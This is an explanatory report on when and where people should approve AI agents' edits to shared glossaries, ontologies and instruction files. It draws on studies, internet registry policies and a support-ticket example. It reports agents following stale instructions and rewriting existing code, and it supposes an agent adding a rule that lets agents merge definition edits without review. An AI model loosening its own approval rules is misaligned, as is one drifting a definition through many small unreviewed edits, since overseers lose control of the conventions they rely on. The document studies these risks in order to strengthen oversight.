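# Human approval of changes that AI systems make to shared conventions and vocabularies

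## Shared conventions, approval gates and a worked example

A shared convention is a rule, name, label or format that several people or AI agents follow because the others follow it. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks with some independence, such as editing files, sorting support tickets or writing code. Many of the conventions that let agents work with one another and with people are kept in ordinary written files, such as a glossary, a list of permitted labels or a page of instructions. People used to write all of these files, but agents now do part of the writing. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, examined 2,870 proposed changes to the files that instruct coding agents in public software projects and found explicit signs of AI authorship or assistance in 963, about a third. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects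 Tell Their Coding Agents*, counted commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history, and found an AI tool's mark on 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that touched such files. Both figures are probably too low, since many people who write with AI leave no mark.

An approval gate is a point where a change stops until a named person accepts it. Whether a change needs a gate depends on what a convention is and on what happens to the change between first draft and daily use.

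### What makes a convention shared

Discussions of convention usually start with the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). Lewis describes coordination problems, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, and more than one combination of choices would suit everybody. For example, it matters little to drivers whether they keep left or right, as long as oncoming drivers do the same. When a telephone call cuts out, either person can ring back if the other waits. A convention is a solution that a group has settled into, and it lasts because nobody gains by departing from it while the others follow it.

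His fuller definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out, concerns a regularity R in how the members of a population P behave in a recurring situation S. R is a convention when five conditions hold in every instance of S, and when this is common knowledge in P (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on):

1. All members conform to R.
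2. Each member expects the rest to conform.
3. The members rank the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. Each prefers that all conform to R, as long as at least all but one do.
5. There is a rival regularity R′, incompatible with R, that each would prefer all to follow if at least all but one followed it.

The fifth condition is the reason people call conventions arbitrary. A support team that uses "urgent" for a reply within four hours could have chosen six hours, or the word "red", but all its members must use the same meaning. In a simple model, two agents score one point each when the writer and reader of a label understand it in the same sense, and zero otherwise. If they already agree and one switches to a new meaning alone, both scores fall to zero. This happens even if the new meaning would earn each agent two points once both adopted it, so a better definition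 can still do harm when only some of its users adopt it.

A convention may begin with an explicit decision. Lewis describes four campers who agree on the direction in which each will look for firewood. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and a newcomer who never promised anything has taken one man's place. Each still searches in his usual direction because he will have the ground there to himself. A glossary also starts as an explicit decision, and it becomes a convention when its users act on it and count on one another to do so.

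Philosophers have disputed nearly every clause of Lewis's definition. Margaret Gilbert gives the example of a social circle with a convention of sending thank-you notes that few members still follow. Lewis must deny that this is a convention, since hardly anyone conforms. Gilbert thinks it is one, because conventions concern what people ought to do as well as what they do. A maintained glossary involves both the prescribed use of a word and its actual use. An approver decides only on the glossary's text, which sets out how agents should use the word, and their behaviour may or may not match it.

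Software agents fit Lewis's account loosely. He wrote about beings with preferences and expectations, and he held that a child who conforms without a reason is not a party to the convention. An agent that treats "urgent" as four hours because a file defines it that way may be in the child's position, in which case the expectations belong to the people who set the agents up. Agents can also switch conventions faster than people. Lewis remarks that a Welsh speaker whose neighbours suddenly took up another language could not follow at once, because he would have to practise. Agents need no practice, so one edit to a file can change the behaviour of every agent that reads it.

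### Vocabularies, ontologies, instruction files and skills

A controlled vocabulary is a maintained list of permitted terms with fixed definitions. Greenberg, McClellan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop and AI*, built a platform for a materials science vocabulary, where a language model drafts definitions and scientists comment on them. The entry for "melt" described a transition from solid to liquid "due to heat". A scientist asked whether the cause was always heat or could be pressure. The last version in the published log, written by the model, still contains "due to heat". The trial had six participants and produced 19 machine-written definitions, which is enough to show that the process can be carried out but not that the definitions are good.

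An ontology adds machine-readable statements of how its terms relate. Biologists use the Cell Ontology to label cell types across data sets. Its December 2025 release held 3,228 terms, according to *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues, 2025). One entry, a type of lung cell, is listed under both "alveolar epithelial cell" and "cuboidal epithelial cell", so a search for either broader term can find data labelled with the narrower one.

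An instruction file guides coding agents working in a repository, the folder that holds a software project and its history. Yang and colleagues call such files executable policy because a machine reads the prose and acts on it. The most common name is AGENTS.md. According to *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026), the file can list where the relevant code is, which commands to run and which files need special handling. The format has no required fields, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees it, and when a project has several such files, the one nearest to the code takes precedence. A typical rule sets the format of commit messages. In Zarzycki's machine-coded count, 36.7% of the files with rules about commit messages specify a pattern called Conventional Commits. Another pattern would work as well if everyone on the project used it.

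A skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which holds a name, a description and instructions for one kind of task. According to the Agent Skills site, the folder can also contain scripts and reference material. For example, a support team might keep a refund skill with the steps for checking an order and a script that calculates the refund.

### The stages of a change

A change to any of these files goes through much the same stages, though small projects skip some.

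A change to a shared convention begins when someone notices a gap. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) lists agents' errors, changes elsewhere in the repository and periodic checks as occasions to review the instructions. Reactive edits made up 48.2% of modifications to GitHub Copilot instruction files, while 65.2% of modifications to CLAUDE.md files, which the coding agent Claude Code reads, accompanied other changes in the project. An agent's failure is weak grounds for a new rule until someone establishes that the instructions contributed to it.

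Next, a model drafts the change. In the Cell Ontology, an editor or outside contributor opens a ticket and an editor triages it. If the literature needs to be searched, an AI research tool writes a first definition with references, and the editor corrects it. An AI agent then writes the change into the ontology and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge an edit into the main copy. An editor has therefore judged the content once before the agent edits the file. The project has merged 73 pull requests from GitHub Copilot in this way.

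The proposed change then goes through automatic tests. *OLIVAW* (Robert, Gandon and Lefrançois, 2025) describes a tool that runs them on ontology projects in GitHub. The platform behind *Where can AI be used?* (2026), an ontology of work activities, blocks edits that would leave an entry without a parent and flags near-duplicates. Some tests also check claims about the subject matter. Earlier versions of the Cell Ontology placed taste receptor cells in the tongue, but arthropods have these cells and no tongue. The editors now record which animals have which cells, so that a reasoner, a program that draws the logical consequences of an ontology, can flag such claims. Instructions in prose don't get this kind of test. Yang and colleagues cite an AGENTS.md rule requiring agents to build with a release of the Go language that did not exist when the author wrote the rule.

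The change then goes to an approval gate, where a person accepts it, sends it back or refuses it. In the Cell Ontology, a human curator reads the pull request and goes back and forth with the agent until the edit is ready to merge.

Adoption, when agents begin to act on a change, can come long after publication. A merge puts new text into the main copy, but people who work from numbered releases get it later (the Cell Ontology now has a release about once a month), and the work-activities platform exports fixed snapshots so that an analysis can keep using an old version. Parts of the same file can also be adopted at different times. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) explains that agents load a skill's description at startup and its body only when they activate the skill. With that design, a new body can take effect at the next activation, but a new description takes effect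 only at the next startup.

Finally, someone revises the change or withdraws it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) treats revision and retirement as a normal part of a skill's life cycle, since stale dependencies can break behaviour that used to work. Zarzycki found that 81.8% of instruction sets had changed since their creation. In *AI Coding Assistants and the Erosion of Ubiquitous Language*, the software developer Duncan Brown wants a glossary under version control, so that people can undo a change by restoring an earlier commit. Doing so restores the text but does not retract the replies that agents sent in the meantime.

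### Approval, monitoring and audit

A person can oversee a change by approving it before it takes effect, monitoring it while it runs, or auditing it later. Under approval, agents keep using the old text until someone accepts the new one. Under monitoring, the change takes effect at once, and a person watches the results and can stop it. In an audit, someone examines changes already in force and orders corrections.

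Approval, monitoring and auditing differ in how much harm they can still prevent. Suppose a wrong definition is meant for support agents who handle 50 tickets an hour. If an approver spots the error, it affects no tickets. If a monitor notices it after two hours, it has already affected 100, and an auditor who checks once every 40 working hours may find 2,000 affected. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the delay that approval adds to every good change.

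Monitoring relies on visible signals, which a change of meaning may not produce. Brown imagines an assistant that renames "Review" to "Assessment" throughout a program. The tests still pass, but the developers and the rest of the company no longer use the same word. An audit needs records, such as the work-activities platform's history of what changed in each entry and who changed it. Approval also has a weakness, since the approver has to judge the proposal before its effects can be seen.

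### Changing a vocabulary and applying it

Adding a label to the permitted list changes the vocabulary, while putting an existing label on a ticket only uses it. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes an automated workflow in the software project Thaw that must attach a priority label to an issue. The agent chooses a label and does not need to change the list. Likewise, the data platform CELLxGENE requires Cell Ontology identifiers on its data sets, and a laboratory that supplies them uses the ontology without changing it.

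Applying the wrong label to a ticket affects only that ticket and takes one correction to fix, but a mistake in a label's definition affects every ticket that carries the label, now or later. Permission to apply labels is therefore no reason to let an agent redefine them, however good its labelling record. Restricting edits to definitions doesn't fully protect them, because agents that keep applying a label loosely can change what it means in practice without making any edit that a person could approve.

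### The support glossary

Consider a company whose customer-support agents share a glossary. A triage agent labels incoming tickets, other agents write replies, a paging agent alerts staff, and a reporting agent counts tickets each month. In the glossary "urgent" means "reply within four hours". "High priority" means "answer before ordinary tickets", with no deadline. One of the agents proposes three changes:

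- add "asap" as a synonym for "urgent";
- redefine "urgent" as "the customer cannot use the product";
- merge "urgent" with "high priority".

Each change takes a line or two in a file, but they belong to different classes. Adding the synonym leaves the definition alone, but customers write "asap" freely, so the four-hour queue may grow. The merger removes a distinction, and once both groups of tickets carry one label, nobody can separate them unless the old labels are kept somewhere.

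The redefinition may well be an improvement, since it describes the customer's problem, while the old entry only set a deadline. Suppose that in March the triage agent labelled 200 tickets "urgent". In 120 of them, the customer could not use the product. The other 80 had a short deadline for another reason, such as an invoice due that day. Another 30 customers could not use the product either, but their tickets were not labelled "urgent" because their contracts allowed a two-day reply. On 1 April a person approves the new definition, and nobody edits a ticket.

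Anyone who now looks up March finds 200 "urgent" tickets and assumes that 200 customers could not use the product. The true number was 150, and 80 of the labelled tickets were about something else. If April brings the same number and mix of tickets, the triage agent will label 150 of them "urgent", and the monthly report will show a fall of a quarter even though customers are no better off.

The paging agent has its own rule, which is to wake the engineer on call if an urgent ticket has had no reply after three hours. The rule used to protect a four-hour promise. Its wording hasn't changed, but it now wakes an engineer for 30 customers whose contracts allow two days and no longer covers the 80 with short deadlines. If only the glossary tied "urgent" to four hours, the promise is gone too.

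In an ontology, software can show some of a change's consequences before anyone approves it. When the Cell Ontology's editors stopped classifying endothelial cells as epithelial cells, that work led to the automatic reclassification of over 40 cell types. The project also has a tool that posts a readable list of such consequences on a pull request. A prose glossary has no reasoner to work out these consequences, so the person who approves the new definition of "urgent" sees one changed line and has to know from elsewhere that a paging rule and a monthly report depend on it.

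The company has to decide which of the agent's proposals should wait for a person's approval, and when that approval should come between first draft and adoption, given that the other agents may act on a new line minutes after the merge. If the agent's next hundred proposals turn out to be sound, the company also has to decide how much it can reduce review and what would be reason to restore it.

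## Which changes to a convention warrant human approval

The argument for making an agent's change wait for a person has four premises:

1. A changed convention persists.
2. It reaches every agent that reads it.
3. Often no test can settle whether it is right.
4. Undoing it costs more the longer agents use it.

If these premises hold, an error in a convention can do damage for a long time and in many places before anyone notices, and fixing it takes more work the longer it stays. A person who rejects the change beforehand prevents all of this. The argument also depends on agents acting on what the files contain and on approvers catching at least some errors. The premises hold more strongly for some changes than for others, so they support reviewing certain classes of change and give little reason to review the rest.

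### Persistence and reach

A wrong definition can stay in force for weeks before someone corrects it, even in a busy project. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes a skill file at the software company Supabase that gave the wrong version of a programming library for 13 days after the company had moved to a newer one. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in the repository of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, required agents to update a document that no longer existed.

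It is less clear how often maintainers update these files. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories where 73.8% of the AI configuration files had no edits after their first commit. Zarzycki, however, reports that 81.8% of instruction sets in public projects had changed since their creation. Part of the gap may come from counting sets rather than files, since a set can hold several files and counts as changed once any of them has. An unedited file may still be correct, but Xu and Wu also cite Treude and Baltes, who ran an automatic check on 356 public repositories. In 23.0% of them, it flagged instructions that mention code the project no longer contains.

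The second premise is nearly true by definition, since a convention that only one agent reads isn't shared. The harm from a bad rule depends on how far each reader relies on the text. It would be smaller if agents noticed the problem and ignored the rule, and Xu and Wu tested whether they do. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required a different convention from the one the existing code followed. For example, the code recorded progress messages with a logging tool, but the file still called for plain print commands. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project, in 160 runs in total.

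The agents followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices, or 90.1%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of its 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still matched the file. Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. In ordinary use a developer might read Claude Code's warning and correct the file, but these runs were unattended.

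### What tests can and cannot settle

A rule in natural language lacks what Yang and colleagues call a "per-change oracle", an automatic way to find out whether a given edit is true, necessary, current or safe. A program may still be able to check parts of a rule, such as whether a file path exists or a command runs, but it can't check whether "urgent" should mean four hours.

Tests don't reliably reveal when agents follow the wrong convention. In 20 of Xu and Wu's runs, Codex CLI followed the outdated file and also rewrote existing code to match it, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of them. In the other 140 runs every test passed, although most of the agents' choices followed a convention that the project didn't use.

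Lewis's fifth condition implies that conventions are arbitrary, so before anyone has adopted one, any choice will do. After that, a switch hurts whoever hasn't switched. A person considering a new meaning of "urgent" therefore needs to find out who relies on the old meaning and whether they can all switch together, but doesn't have to decide whether the new meaning is ideal.

Many lines in these files aren't arbitrary and can be wrong, such as a rule to build with a release of Go that doesn't exist. Xu and Wu also cite an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, in which an outdated rule called for floating-point numbers in calculations with money. The agents followed the rule, even though the existing code counted whole cents, which avoids the small rounding errors that floating-point arithmetic can introduce.

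Human approval adds little when a new name has no users yet. If an agent calls a new tag "refund-late" instead of "late-refund", a person can do little more than check that no such tag already exists, and a program can do that.

### The cost of going back

The fourth premise still seems to hold under version control. Restoring an old line takes seconds, however long ago someone replaced it, but repairing whatever agents did with the new line takes longer. In the support glossary, for example, the new definition of "urgent" removes the label from 80 tickets a month and adds it to 30, so 110 a month are labelled differently. If the company goes back to the old definition after a week, about 25 tickets need correcting, and after six months, 660 do. They are also hard to find, because most of them lost the label and are now mixed in with the ordinary tickets, so someone would have to search those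 too.

Codex CLI's rewrites raise the same problem in software. They removed a median of 198 lines from 9 existing files, and correcting AGENTS.md afterwards would not have restored those files. Version control can help, because it also tracks the code, but only if someone notices the change before other work builds on it. It can't undo effects outside the repository, such as replies that customers have already read.

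If the company deletes its tickets after 90 days, the number of wrong labels stops rising after about three months. When all uses of a vocabulary are short-lived, the fourth premise is weak, and correcting mistakes afterwards may be good enough.

### Small edits and their effects

A more practical objection is that most edits are too trivial to delay for approval. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, compared the first and last versions of 2,608 skills whose text had changed. The median net growth was only 18 words, but 55.0% of the revisions added or removed a constraint, a conditional rule or a numbered step. Another 19% changed examples or code without changing a rule, and 14% changed only prose. These revisions typically span two commits, so the trivial share of single commits may be higher.

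Wang and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether a changed rule alters what agents do. They chose rules that maintainers had added and that named something checkable, such as a command or a file. For each rule, a language model wrote a request that needed the rule but didn't mention it. An agent then worked on the request in a closed test environment, with either the old or the new version of the skill. The researchers judged the agent by whether it took the required action, such as running the command, reading the file or writing a file that contained the right identifier, and not by what it claimed in its answer.

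On 80 tasks from 57 repositories, the new version raised the rate at which four agents took the required action by an average of 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 31). The rate rose from 62% to 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 44% to 80% for Devstral Small, an open coding model. Judges who didn't know which version an agent had used also rated the finished work correct more often, by an average of 10 percentage points across three agents (interval 4 to 17).

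The effect is smaller in everyday use. In the main test, the prompt included the whole skill from the start. When the agents had to decide for themselves whether to open it, as they do in real tools, the gain fell to 0.12 (interval 0.06 to 0.18). Every request in the test also needed the rule, whereas Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of later commits in a rule's area do. If the rule has no effect on the other requests, the average gain per request drops from 0.23 to about 0.06.

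Deletions also matter, because removing a rule lowered compliance with it by 0.27 to 0.33 on each of eight models in tests with single answers. Edits that changed only prose or examples moved compliance with the existing rules by only 0.017, on four fairly small models. The objection that changes are too trivial to need approval is therefore fair for edits that leave every rule unchanged, which made up about a third of the revisions.

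*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) may seem to contradict this. It gave four coding agents 300 tasks from a standard benchmark and 138 from projects that had their own instruction files, and counted how many solutions passed the tests. Compared with having no file, model-generated instruction files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the first group of tasks and 2% on the second, while files provided by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% and 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

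Yet the agents in that experiment did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when none did. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes evidence that agents read and followed a file from evidence that the file helped, which comes from success rates and costs. Wang and colleagues measured single rules on requests that needed them. Gloaguen and colleagues measured whole files on tasks that may have needed few of the files' rules, and their tests checked whether a program works, which it can do while ignoring the project's conventions for names or log messages.

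An approver should therefore expect agents to follow a new rule, but should not assume that the rule will help. If whole instruction files make so little difference to success, many single bad lines probably do little harm to success either. Both studies include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now an older model, but Xu and Wu found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol followed files just as readily. None of these experiments changed the definition of a word like "urgent", so the evidence for glossaries is indirect.

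### How internet registries grade scrutiny

Since the 1990s, the people who run the internet's protocols have given different changes to shared vocabularies different levels of scrutiny. Computers can exchange messages only if they agree on the numbers and names in them, which the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) lists in registries. Whoever creates a registry chooses a policy for accepting new entries. *Guidelines for Writing an IANA Considerations Section in RFCs* (Cotton et al., 2017) defines ten such policies. It is RFC 8126, part of the series in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes its standards.

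| Policy | What a new entry needs |
|---|---|
| Private Use | Nothing; each site uses the values as it likes, and IANA keeps no record |
| Experimental Use | Nothing, but the values serve only for experiments |
| Hierarchical Allocation | Approval by whoever administers that part of the list |
| First Come First Served | A well-formed request that duplicates no existing entry |
| Expert Review | Approval by a designated expert |
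| Specification Required | Approval by an expert, and a permanent public specification |
| RFC Required | Publication in an RFC of any kind |
| IETF Review | An RFC that has the consensus of the IETF |
| Standards Action | An IETF standards-track or best-practice RFC |
| IESG Approval | Approval by the IETF's steering group, as a rarely used fallback |

The policies grow stricter from First Come First Served to Standards Action, except that Expert Review and Specification Required count as equally strict. A single registry can use several of them. For example, TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, has a registry of certificate types with 256 possible values. Values 0 to 63 need a Standards Action, values 64 to 223 need a specification and an expert's approval, and anyone may use values 224 to 255 privately.

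Cotton and colleagues advise designers to choose the least strict policy that suits a registry, and want a specific justification for anything stricter than expert review. If registration is slow or burdensome, people skip it, and the registry no longer reflects what is in use. This could happen at the support company if a synonym took a week to approve and staff kept their own lists instead. The strict policies are for scarce values, entries with security implications, and changes that could damage a protocol, including new elements that change the meaning of existing operations. The proposal to redefine "urgent" is close to that last case.

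*Guidelines for Writing an IANA Considerations Section in RFCs* (Baber and Tanamal, 2026), a draft of the next edition, keeps all ten policies. The first edition dates from 1998, and such long use is good evidence that people can work with a scale like this. It is weaker evidence that the lines between policies are in the right places, since neither edition gives figures on how many bad entries each policy lets through. Most registry entries are also arbitrary numbers or short names, whereas a glossary contains more that can be wrong.

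### Criteria for classes of change

The most useful distinction is between adding an entry and altering one that people already use. Adding an entry normally leaves the meaning of old records unchanged. Redefining an entry changes how people will read those records, merging two entries removes a difference between records, and deleting an entry leaves records with an undefined label. Cotton and colleagues say that whoever controls a registered value should not, in most cases, use it for a new purpose, and that a protocol no longer compatible with the value's current use should get a new value.

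Under this advice, the company would add a term to the support glossary instead of redefining "urgent". "Urgent" would still mean that a reply is due within four hours, and "blocked" would mean that the customer cannot use the product. March's 200 tickets would remain correctly labelled, and the paging rule would still protect the four-hour promise. However, the glossary would be longer, and agents may confuse the two labels, which often apply to the same ticket.

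Additions can still do harm, though. Of the changes to instruction files that Yang and colleagues collected, 67.1% only added content, often a whole new file. Letting all additions through without approval would exempt most of what agents propose. An addition warrants closer review when it changes which cases fall under an existing entry, as "asap" does.

Whether a change needs approval also depends on its scope. An agent may keep private labels in its own working notes without anyone's approval. A label stops being private when another agent starts to read it, whatever its author intended. If the triage agent marks some tickets "check again" for its own use and the reporting agent begins to count them, the label has become a convention without anyone approving it. A company therefore has to check who reads a label, because one kept in a private file may no longer be private.

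Changes of form usually need less scrutiny than changes of meaning, and machines can do much of the checking. According to Baber and Tanamal, IANA's staff can check a request for illegal characters or a working link. They cannot judge whether a proposed name is too generic or whether a specification really covers its claimed topic, so they send those questions to an expert. But changes of form and changes of meaning can look alike. In one project that Wang and colleagues describe, a file named changelog.md became _changelog.md, and an instruction without the underscore then pointed to a file that didn't exist. Or suppose an agent tidies up "reply within four hours" to "reply within four working hours". With a nine-to-five working day, the deadline for a ticket that arrives at four on a Friday afternoon would move from eight that evening to noon on Monday.

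Terminologists, who maintain vocabularies professionally, divide the work along similar lines. In *Exploring the Human–AI Continuum in Terminology Management*, Ralli, Di Nunzio and colleagues (2026) consider limited human oversight enough for term extraction, where software collects candidate terms from a body of text. They ask for strong oversight of definitions, because a definition has to distinguish a concept from its neighbours and fluent wording doesn't show that it does. They also want strong oversight of any task where errors can spread into legal or medical documents. They consider AI suited to suggesting synonyms, but leave people to decide which terms a vocabulary prefers, admits or retires. Under this scheme, an agent may propose "asap", but a person would have to admit it. The scheme is a proposal from experienced practitioners, who didn't measure how many errors each arrangement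 lets through.

The number of dependants matters because each agent, rule or report that uses an entry is another place where a change can go wrong. But the count alone can mislead, because some dependants matter more than others. A paging rule that wakes engineers at night for anything marked "urgent" may deserve more attention than ten agents that only display the word. Some dependants are also easy to miss. A search for "urgent" finds the paging rule, but not a contract that promises "priority handling" and relies on the same queue.

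How hard a change is to reverse depends partly on how it is made. If each ticket keeps its old label in a second field, the company can undo the merger of "urgent" with "high priority" for earlier tickets, though it would still have to sort later ones by hand. An approver can often ask for a safer version like this, which may need less scrutiny.

Changes to the approval rules themselves need a person's approval, even when they are short and look harmless. For example, an agent might add this line to an instruction file: "Agents may merge edits to definitions once the automatic tests pass." The line breaks nothing today, but it could let through many bad definitions later. In the internet's registries, changing how a registry accepts entries follows a process similar to creating the registry, normally with a document of the same status. Ralli and colleagues likewise reserve workflows and user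 permissions for people.

Xu and Wu repeated their experiment with one sentence added to the user's own instruction file, which gave existing code precedence over documentation when the two disagreed. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. This was an improvement in their projects because they had made the file the outdated source every time. In a project that has adopted a new convention but hasn't converted its code yet, the same sentence would probably keep agents using the old one.

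### A rule for deciding when to review

The criteria pull in different directions for many changes, and a simple comparison of costs can help to weigh them. Let *p* be the chance that a proposed change has a defect, *s* the share of defects that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss that catching one avoids, and *c* the cost of the review. Without review, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With review, the company pays *c* and still suffers the defects that the reviewer misses, so the expected total is *c* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L*. The second amount is smaller than the first when

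*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*.

All the amounts need the same unit, such as minutes of staff time. *c* should include the time spent reading, the delay to good changes, and the occasional good change that a reviewer wrongly refuses. *L* should include only the loss up to the point when someone would have noticed the defect without the review, so good monitoring makes *L* smaller.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that adding the synonym "asap" is a mistake, the reviewer catches 60% of mistakes, and a mistake takes 30 minutes to fix. A review would then save an expected 0.02 × 0.6 × 30 = 0.36 minutes but take 5 minutes. A company that reviewed a hundred such synonyms would spend 500 minutes to save 36. It might instead give the whole class a standing approval, within stated limits.

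For the redefinition of "urgent", suppose there is a 5% chance of a defect, the same 60% chance that the reviewer catches it, and a loss of 3,000 minutes (50 hours) if no one does. Correcting the 660 tickets from six months of use would take 2,640 of those minutes, at four minutes each, and repairing the paging rule and the monthly reports would take more. The expected saving from a careful review is 0.05 × 0.6 × 3,000 = 90 minutes, and the review takes 15.

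Most of the criteria affect *L*. It rises when more things depend on the convention or when the change is harder to reverse, and it stays low when the convention's scope is private. Automatic checks of form lower *p* before a person sees the change. The gap between the two examples comes almost entirely from *L*, which is a hundred times larger for the redefinition. Both edits are about a line long, so the length of an edit is a poor guide to whether it needs review.

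### Where the rule fails

Nobody knows *p* for a new kind of change, and a company that has just started to let agents edit its glossary has no record to estimate it from. The company can instead work out how large *p* would have to be for review to save more time than it takes on average. For the synonym, this threshold is 5 ÷ (0.6 × 30), or about 28%. For the redefinition, it is 15 ÷ (0.6 × 3,000), or about 0.8%. Few people would put the chance of a bad synonym above 28% or feel sure that the chance of a bad redefinition is below 0.8%, so neither decision needs an exact figure. Changes in between are harder to decide. A new label for billing disputes, with a possible loss of 400 minutes and a 10-minute review, has a threshold of about 4%, and without data the company can only guess whether *p* is above or below that.

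The share of defects that the reviewer catches, *s*, is also uncertain, and 60% may be too high. Yang and colleagues found no substantive review for more than 70% of the instruction-file changes they examined. If the redefinition has a 5% chance of a defect, reviewing it isn't worthwhile if the reviewer catches fewer than one defect in ten. Approval given without thought falls below that threshold and still takes time.

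Averages also hide rare but severe losses. Suppose that adding "asap" has, besides its ordinary risk, one chance in a thousand of flooding the four-hour queue so badly that the company breaks its contract with a large customer. If that loss is equivalent to 20,000 minutes, it adds 0.001 × 0.6 × 20,000 = 12 minutes to the expected saving, and the synonym is now worth its 5-minute review. The company may never have seen this risk and could easily have left it out of the calculation. Some losses are also so large that a company wouldn't accept them however unlikely they were, so it shouldn't use an average to decide. The registry guidelines reflect this where security is at stake. They give lists of acceptable encryption algorithms as an example of when strict review may be right, without estimating how often a bad algorithm turns up.

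Even when each estimate is right, the rule can fail because it is applied to one edit at a time. Suppose an agent makes twelve small changes to the entry for "urgent" over a few months. One adds "asap", another adds "cannot log in", and a third excludes questions about invoices. If each looks like the synonym, reviewing it has an expected saving of 0.36 minutes, so it passes without review. The twelve together come to 4.32 minutes, still less than the time one review takes. But without any person having approved it, "urgent" may now in practice mean that the customer cannot use the product, which is the redefinition for which a review was worth 90 minutes.

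A company can guard against this by comparing each proposed version of an entry with the last version a person approved, instead of the usual comparison with the previous version. The twelfth edit then shows up as a new definition. It is hard to decide how much accumulated change should trigger a review, because a count of altered words would miss the "working hours" change and stop many harmless rewordings. It is simpler to have a person reread an entry after a fixed number of edits, and to set that number lower for important entries like "urgent".

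## Where in the workflow the approval should sit

A person can approve a change to a shared convention at five points: before an agent drafts it, after machine checks but before publication, between publication and general adoption, at each use of the changed entry, or after the change has been in force for a while. The second point is the best default for most changes that need approval, because the reviewer can judge the exact text before any agent acts on it. Each of the other points is useful in some cases, and some workflows combine two of them.

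### Five positions for the reviewer

| Position | What the reviewer can see | Harm done by the time the reviewer finds an error | Work that arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before drafting | The request and the reason for it | None | Every request, though each is short |
| After machine checks, before publication | The exact text, the check results and some predicted effects | One wasted draft | Every draft that passes the checks |
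| Between publication and general adoption | How the new text worked for a small group | Whatever that group did with it | Each published change, with trial results to read |
| At each use | One real case | None, if the reviewer stops that use | Every use of the entry |
| After the fact | The actual effects | Everything since adoption | As much as the auditor chooses to read |

Approval before drafting stops bad ideas with little effort, but it can't settle the wording. Suppose someone at the support company asks for "urgent" to reflect how badly a problem affects the customer. The request sounds sensible, and a reviewer can agree to it in a minute. The agent then drafts "the customer cannot use the product", which excludes 80 of the tickets that carried the label in March. The reviewer never saw that wording, so the draft needs separate approval.

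OntoCode's *ADR-0006 — AI changes require preview before apply*, a design rule for an ontology-editing tool, places approval after the AI drafts a change and before the tool applies it. Software validates the draft and shows the user a preview. If the user explicitly approves, the tool applies the edit and logs it. The document lists two drawbacks, an extra step for the user and a delay for large proposals, but reports no test results.

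In *A-SAW*, Klatt, Di Grazia and Schneider (2026) studied a similar gate at a large software company. An agent there drafts documents that describe how the parts of a system fit together, and it must take each part's name from one shared list. An automatic check looks for names that aren't on the list, and then a person must approve the draft. Thirteen practitioners tried the workflow for half an hour each. Eleven rejected using output that no person had reviewed, though their opinion doesn't measure what reviewers catch.

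The agent's strengths and weaknesses are a more useful guide to where reviewers should focus. On the researchers' scoring scheme, its documents scored 99% for machine-readability and 93% for consistency, but 79% for traceability, which covers links back to requirements and reasons for decisions. Klatt and colleagues advise concentrating review where the agent has to infer something that isn't in the repository. In the support glossary, an agent can look up which labels exist, but it may have to guess what the company has promised its customers.

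A trial between publication and general adoption can show effects that a preview misses. For example, one product's support team might use the new definition of "urgent" for two weeks, and the reviewer would learn that engineers are being woken for customers whose contracts allow two days. But partial adoption of a convention can cause errors, so the trial group should include everyone who sends or receives tickets with that label. If that is the whole company, an agent can instead apply the new definition to old tickets without acting on the results, which the company could do before publication. For March, this would show 80 tickets losing the label and 30 gaining it.

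Whoever adopts a published text can review it again first. CellGuide, a reference section of the CELLxGENE data platform, has longer descriptions of cell types that a language model wrote and experts reviewed. Tan and colleagues report that the Cell Ontology's editors review these descriptions again before including them and have accepted 434 so far.

Approving each use of a common entry takes a lot of time. If a person spends half a minute confirming each of the 200 "urgent" tickets in a month, this takes 100 minutes for one label, while carefully reviewing the label's new definition took 15 minutes once. Approval at each use also does little to expose a bad definition. A reviewer who checks whether a ticket fits the new definition will confirm "urgent" for a customer who is locked out but has a two-day contract, because the ticket does fit. Approval at each use makes more sense when a single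 use can do serious harm, such as paying a large refund.

An audit after a change can use evidence that wasn't available earlier, such as the fall in April's count of urgent tickets. By then, agents may have mislabelled hundreds of tickets. That risk is acceptable for a synonym that takes half an hour to fix. For riskier changes, an audit can supplement approval.

### The Cell Ontology workflow

In the Cell Ontology's workflow, people are involved both before and after the agent's edit. Whoever requests a new term fills in a ticket form with a preferred name, synonyms, a definition with a reference, the anatomical structure that contains the cell, and any concerns. An editor then assesses the ticket's scope and priority and notes open questions. If an AI research tool has drafted the definition, the editor also checks the references and removes irrelevant or unsupported claims. The agent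 writes the term into the ontology and opens a pull request only when the ticket has all the details. The edit then goes through automatic checks for structural and logical errors before a curator works through it with the agent and merges it.

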